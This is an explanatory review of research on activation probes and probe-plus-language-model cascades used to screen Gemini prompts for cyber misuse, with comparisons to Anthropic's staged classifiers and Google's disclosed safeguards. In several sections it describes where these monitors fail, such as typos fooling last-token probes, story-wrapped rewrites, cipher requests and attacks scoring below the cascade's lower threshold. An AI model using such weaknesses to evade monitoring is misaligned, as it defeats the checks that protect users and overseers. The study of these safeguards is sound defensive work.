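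The team does calculate this kind of uncertainty for the language-model classifiers. Applying its formula to the selected probe, with the inferred sizes, gives a margin of about 0.4 points on either side of 2.64%. Most of that margin comes from the 812 long ordinary prompts, because they are few and heavily weighted. Each one that the probe flags adds 0.05 points to the error, so a change of two flagged prompts would be enough to account for the difference between the selected probe and the final AlphaEvolve design. The team tested all the designs on the same prompts, so comparisons between them are somewhat more reliable than this margin suggests.

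### Results on an open model

The cyber-misuse data are private, so other researchers cannot repeat the main experiment. The closest substitute is the team's test on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, which used 12 public datasets and 100 seeds for each design on each dataset. In that test, the attention probe performed slightly better than the selected design.

The two AlphaEvolve designs matched the attention probe's median AUROC of about 0.983, and MultiMax matched the selected design's 0.979. A well-tuned linear probe from earlier work, a logistic regression, reached 0.951. These figures come from the paper's table, which shows nine datasets. The paper's text gives 0.975 for the leading designs and 0.944 for logistic regression. The ranking is similar in both, and the top designs differ very little.

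This check supports the claim that the new designs can learn many kinds of distinction, but it involves no distribution shift.

### Ordinary typos

Three studies by other researchers test probes under conditions that the DeepMind paper did not cover. None of them uses Gemini or the selected design. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) examined ordinary typing mistakes. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. They then made about three small changes to each prompt, mostly near the end, such as hitting a neighbouring key or leaving out a full stop.

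A probe that reads only the last token of the prompt caught 97.4% of malicious prompts before the changes and 85.4% after, with false alarms held at 1%. Attention and MultiMax probes lost only about half a percentage point. A typo turns the activation vector at its own token by around 50 degrees on average, but the effect fades to less than 15% of that within about ten tokens. A typo near the end of the prompt can therefore disrupt a last-token probe, while probes that read every token still have many unaffected ones to rely on. Replacing the linear probe at the last token with a small neural network did not help.

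When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, the attention and MultiMax probes lost about 4 points. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt lost 17, because it couldn't give the damaged tokens less weight. The selected Gemini design also reads every token and takes the highest-scoring windows, so it would probably handle typos about as well as the attention and MultiMax probes, but nobody has tested this.

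### Unfamiliar datasets

Unfamiliar data reduced the probes' performance much more than typos did. David and colleagues also left out one dataset at a time, trained the probes on the other 28 and tested them on the missing one. The last-token probe's AUROC had been 0.998 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. On the seven left-out datasets that contained both benign and malicious prompts, the five designs had average AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92, with the attention probe highest. On a dataset of harmless multi-turn conversations in which an assistant uses software tools, every design flagged more than 97% of the prompts.

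David and Fomin tried to reduce this loss by adding a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the answer the user receives. They used 13 benchmarks and three open models, and always tested the probe on a benchmark it had not been trained on.

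The instruction raised AUROC by up to about 4 points on a scale of 100 for probes that read a single token, and it usually helped attention and MultiMax probes too. Asking the model to sort the input into meaningless classes called A and B raised AUROC almost as much as naming the real classes. But on Llama, with false alarms held at 1%, the A/B version lowered the share of attacks caught by 8 points compared with no instruction, while naming the real classes raised it by 20 points. A higher AUROC therefore does not guarantee a better monitor at the low false alarm rates that a public service needs.

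Detection was poor even with the better instruction, which named the real classes. Averaged over the nine benchmarks with malicious prompts, the single-token probes caught 18% to 31% of those prompts without an instruction, depending on the model, and 35% to 51% with the better one. These benchmarks cover jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) rather than cyber misuse specifically. The selected probe missed a much smaller share of short attacks, but that result is not directly comparable because its test prompts resemble its training data.

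### Very few attack examples

A company that discovers a new kind of attack may have only a handful of examples of it but almost unlimited ordinary traffic. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether the extra benign data helps. They trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B to recognise spam emails and from Llama-3.3-70B to recognise dishonest answers. One version used equal numbers of benign and positive examples. The other used 1,750 benign emails or 340 honest answers, regardless of the number of positives.

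With one to ten positive examples, the larger benign sets raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain nearly disappeared. The DeepMind training set has nearly 2,000 short attacks, far more than the number at which this method helped. The method could be more useful for the 41 multi-turn attacks, although that is still more than the one to ten examples that produced the gains above.

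Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o-mini to write more spam examples. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as adding the same number of real ones, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse on average, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails. The benefit of extra benign data also did not clearly carry over to a new source. On text-message spam, email probes trained with one to ten positives and many benign emails had an AUROC 0.012 higher than the balanced probes, but they caught about 3 percentage points less of the spam at a 1% false alarm rate.

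## Comparing the probe with a language-model classifier and combining them

Unlike a probe, a language-model classifier needs no training examples. Kramár et al. tested classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, all with the same instruction, which they got from colleagues. Flash had the lowest weighted error at 2.04%, followed by Pro at 2.21%, the selected probe at 2.64% and Flash Lite at 3.71%. Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language models.

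A rough calculation makes that ratio plausible. If each activation has 4,000 numbers, the probe's first layer, which is 100 units wide, needs 400,000 multiplications per token. A language model that uses 10 billion parameters per token needs about 10 billion, or 25,000 times as many. (Both sizes are invented, since Google has not published the real ones.)

| Test set | Flash | Pro | Flash Lite | Selected probe |
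|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short (flagged) | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.75% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, long (flagged) | 0.74% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1.23% |
| Hard negatives, short (flagged) | 14.09% | 6.71% | 25.50% | 6.71% |
| Hard negatives, multi-turn (flagged) | 19.67% | 13.11% | 14.75% | 11.48% |
| Attacks, short (missed) | 8.58% | 16.01% | 11.37% | 8.58% |
| Attacks, long (missed) | 6.06% | 13.42% | 55.41% | 3.03% |
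| Attacks, multi-turn (missed) | 13.51% | 20.85% | 27.41% | 26.25% |
| Attacks, known jailbreaks (missed) | 8.74% | 10.64% | 10.64% | 2.41% |
| Attacks, newly rewritten (missed) | 20.65% | 33.87% | 41.76% | 42.46% |

Flash and the probe miss the same share of short attacks. Flash does much better on multi-turn attacks and on the newly rewritten ones, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each request inside a story. The probe does better on long attacks and known jailbreaks, and it flags about half as many hard negatives. Kramár and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Jack Youstra and others, who found that probes defend better than language models against requests written in cipher. Each kind of classifier does better on some prompts, which is a good reason to try combining them.

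The probe's weighted error is 0.6 points higher than Flash's. Its extra false alarms on ordinary traffic add about 0.4 points and its extra misses add another 0.4, while its better performance on hard negatives subtracts 0.3. The gap is only slightly larger than the 0.5 points or so that could come from the limited number of test prompts, if the team's formula for the language models' error bars is applied to both classifiers.

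The team tuned the probe's threshold to minimize the weighted error. A language-model classifier returns only a verdict, so they could adjust only the wording of its instruction. They wrote eight alternatives, some with extra guidance on cases that earlier classifiers had got wrong, but none reduced both false alarms and misses on short prompts. They therefore kept the original instruction, though Flash or Pro might have scored slightly better with a wording chosen to minimize the weighted error.

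Kramár and colleagues overstate the probes' results in places. They write in one figure caption that the probes perform better than language models, and in the results section that the selected probe's MultiMax variant outperforms all of them. But in the main table that variant has an error of 2.50%, higher than both Flash and Pro. In the introduction, they more accurately describe the best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro, and better than Flash Lite.

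### How the weight on misses changes the ranking

The team originally gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the lower weight led to very high miss rates. They published both sets of results. With a weight of 1, the selected probe has the lowest error at 0.88%, followed by Pro at 0.94%, Flash at 1.32% and Flash Lite at 1.78%. The caption may date from that earlier version. However, the claim about the MultiMax variant is wrong even with a weight of 1, since the variant's error is 0.95%.

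Both comparisons use the same language-model verdicts, but the probe's threshold is higher in the one where misses matter less. At that threshold, the probe flags only 0.21% of short ordinary prompts, but it misses 16.71% of short attacks and 69.61% of the newly rewritten ones.

In the earlier example of 100 attacks per million prompts, reducing the weight on misses from 5 to 1 means that a missed attack counts as much as about 200 false alarms instead of about 1,000. Based on the published rates, Flash beats Pro when the weight is above about 3.7. The probe at its higher threshold beats Pro only when the weight is below about 1.3, although a threshold between the two published ones might extend that range.

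The reversal also depends on averaging the error rates within each group first. If every test set had the full weight that the paper's formula gives it, Pro would score 1.44%, Flash 1.60% and the probe 1.65%, even with misses weighted at 1. The evidence that the probe can beat the larger language models is therefore weak, though there is much stronger evidence that it comes close at a tiny fraction of the running cost.

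### Why a flag needs a second look

Suppose Gemini receives 10 million short prompts, of which 100 are attacks. At the main threshold, the selected probe flags about 91 of the attacks and about 70,000 harmless prompts, or roughly 770 false alarms for every attack caught. A person who spent one minute on each flagged prompt would need almost 1,200 hours to check them all. If Google instead blocked every flagged prompt, it would refuse about 70,000 harmless requests.

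Running Flash on all 10 million prompts would also catch about 91 attacks, with about 25,000 false alarms, at more than 10,000 times the cost. Running Flash only on the prompts the probe flags is much cheaper. If the two classifiers made mistakes independently, this second check would leave about 175 false alarms and 84 caught attacks. But Flash would probably also flag the harmless prompts that the probe flags, so the number of remaining false alarms could be anywhere up to the 25,000 that Flash would raise alone.

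Checking only the flagged prompts has another limitation, which is that it cannot recover any attack the probe has let through.

### How a cascade works

A cascade runs a cheap classifier first and an expensive one only when necessary. Paul Viola and Michael Jones used the idea for object detection in 2001, with cheap early stages that rejected most of an image. In the DeepMind version, the probe's score $s$ determines who decides, using two thresholds $t_0$ and $t_1$:

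$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{benign} & \text{if } s \le t_0 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } t_0 < s < t_1 \\ \text{attack} & \text{if } s \ge t_1 \end{cases}$$

The band between the thresholds can include prompts that the probe alone would have let through, so the language model can correct the probe's misses as well as its false alarms. But an attack that scores below $t_0$ never reaches the language model, so an attack disguised well enough to score that low gets past the whole cascade.

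An invented example with six prompts shows how the combination can beat both of its parts:

| Prompt, lowest probe score first | True kind | Flash's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | benign | attack |
| 2 | benign | benign |
| 3 | attack | attack |
| 4 | benign | benign |
| 5 | attack | benign |
| 6 | attack | attack |

Flash alone makes two mistakes, on prompts 1 and 5. The probe alone makes at least one, because it cannot flag prompt 3 without also flagging prompt 4, which has a higher score. The cascade makes no mistakes if it sends prompts 3 and 4 to Flash and the probe classifies the rest. If it also sent prompts 1 and 5 to Flash, it would repeat Flash's two mistakes.

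To find good thresholds, the team first tried a band of equal width on either side of the probe's usual threshold. Their better method lets the two sides differ. It starts with every prompt going to the language model and then hands prompts over to the probe from both ends of the ranking. For each handover, it calculates how much the weighted error rises or falls. Choices at one end do not affect the other, so the method can always take whichever step saves language-model calls at the lowest cost in added error. The result is a frontier: the lowest error achievable at each level of spending. (Kramár and colleagues credit Gemini 3.0 Pro DeepThink and other models with suggesting the core of this method, which the researchers then checked and edited.)

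Some points on the frontier require randomization. In the example, suppose the budget allows only one prompt in six to go to Flash. Any fixed pair of thresholds that fits the budget still makes one mistake. But the operator could toss a coin and use the probe alone on heads and the two-prompt cascade on tails, which averages one Flash call and half a mistake. Mixing neighbouring policies this way gives the points on the straight lines between them, and the frontier is the lower edge of the shape these lines form, known as the lower convex hull.

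Reaching the lowest error never requires choosing at random between two settings, because the average of two error rates cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. Avoiding randomness is also better for security. Kramár and colleagues cite Best-of-N jailbreaking, described by John Hughes and others in 2024, in which an attacker repeats a request until a random process gives the desired result. With fixed thresholds, attackers at least cannot get a different verdict by resending exactly the same prompt.

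### The cascade's results

When the selected probe sent 8% of prompts to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone. Sending more than 8% raised the error. Pro and Flash Lite also did better with the probe than without it. Flash had lower error than Pro at every cost, even though the team ignored the cost of the reasoning text that Pro generates before classifying a prompt.

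These improvements are uncertain because most of the error bars overlap, and the researchers warn against reading much into the order of the results. It is also unclear how they chose the thresholds. They write in one place that they set the thresholds on validation data, but in another that they tried a range of thresholds and plotted the results on the test data. Picking the best point on the test data would make the cascade look somewhat better than it is. The researchers consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, but their better method has two thresholds.

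The error bars are based on a formula that cannot describe the cascade's gain. It approximates the cascade's error as an average of the two classifiers' errors, weighted by the share of prompts each one decides. At 8% deferral, this gives an error of about 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone. The formula treats the deferred prompts as typical, but a cascade works by deferring the prompts that the probe is likely to get wrong.

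The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of prompts deferred at the point with the lowest error, 8% in the main text and about 3% in the appendix. The introduction claims that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt costs the same, deferring 8% costs about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, and deferring 3% about a thirty-third. Getting to a fiftieth would require deferring only 2%. The claim might refer to a cheaper cascade that still beats Flash without reaching the lowest error, or the deferred prompts might be shorter than average, but the researchers explain neither figure.

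The cost of running Flash could also differ in real use. Going by the sizes in the previous section, more than a third of the test prompts are attacks, mostly known jailbreaks. If the 8% deferred to Flash is an unweighted share of those prompts, it is a poor guide to a service where nearly all prompts are harmless. At that rate, Flash would have to read 800,000 of the 10 million prompts in the earlier example, over ten times as many as the probe flags, but a service whose traffic is mostly harmless and easy to classify might defer far fewer.

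### Anthropic's staged classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports results for a larger system of the same kind, which uses multi-layer probes and guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage screens every exchange using little compute and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. Because a first-stage flag only triggers a closer check, the first stage can raise many more false alarms than would be acceptable in a classifier that refuses requests by itself.

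The complete system adds less than a fortieth of the computation of Anthropic's exchange classifier, a single model that reads each answer together with its conversation. It needs about an eighth of the computation of a two-stage cascade without probes. These figures imply that staging alone reduced computation by a factor of about five, and that adding probes reduced it by a further factor of about eight.

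Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, or about 5,000 refusals in 10 million exchanges. The selected probe would raise 70,000 false alarms on 10 million short prompts. These figures are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic measured real traffic on a different subject, while the DeepMind test used coding requests, which are unusually easy to confuse with cyberattacks.

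Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's systems without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that reliably got highly detailed answers to all the target questions. The DeepMind team did not run a comparable human test of its cascade. Because Anthropic's system also reads the model's answers, its results do not show that a cascade limited to users' prompts would resist attacks as well.

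Anthropic extended its probes to cyber misuse when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, announcing six new probes to track different forms of misuse. It said it might block traffic in real time when it detected malicious use, and that this would cause some friction for legitimate security researchers.

### What Google has disclosed about its deployment

Kramár and colleagues thank a Google team called Gemini Introspection for adding probes to the public versions of Gemini. They do not say which architecture Google chose, so the probe they selected may not be the one in Gemini. They also do not say where Google set the threshold, whether a language model checks the flagged prompts, what happens to those prompts, or how often the live probes make mistakes.

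Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes some of Google's other safeguards, including filters that customers cannot switch off, content filters with adjustable thresholds, and "Gemini as a filter", a language-model classifier for subtler cases that the other filters might miss. Customers can therefore build their own staged checks on top of whatever Google runs internally.

Google published more information with Gemini 4 Argon, which it released in October 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about a page on safeguards that operate while the model is in use. It has separate sections on how well the safeguards cover cyber misuse and how well they withstand jailbreaks, and another on monitoring after launch and action against users' accounts.

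Google uses three layers of real-time protection against jailbreaks, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian summary of Dragan and Popa's (2026) blog post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The first layer analyses the request and its conversation. The second uses internal components to look for dangerous inputs that seem harmless. The third monitors the model's reasoning and can interrupt a conversation that becomes a problem. The second layer sounds like activation probes, but the summary does not explain how it works. The third goes beyond the probes in the DeepMind paper, which read only the user's side of the conversation before Gemini answers.

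On 30 September, Google also announced that it would withhold Argon from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first users were selected cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program, who received the model without its cyber guardrails. Everyone else would have to wait, Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*. On 13 October, Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers and widened access to Fairwind, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

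Vetting lets Google tell a defender from an attacker even when both send the same prompt. It also reduces the harm from false alarms on hard negatives, because security professionals with approved access can do work that the public version might block. Defenders outside the program still face the same safeguards as everyone else.
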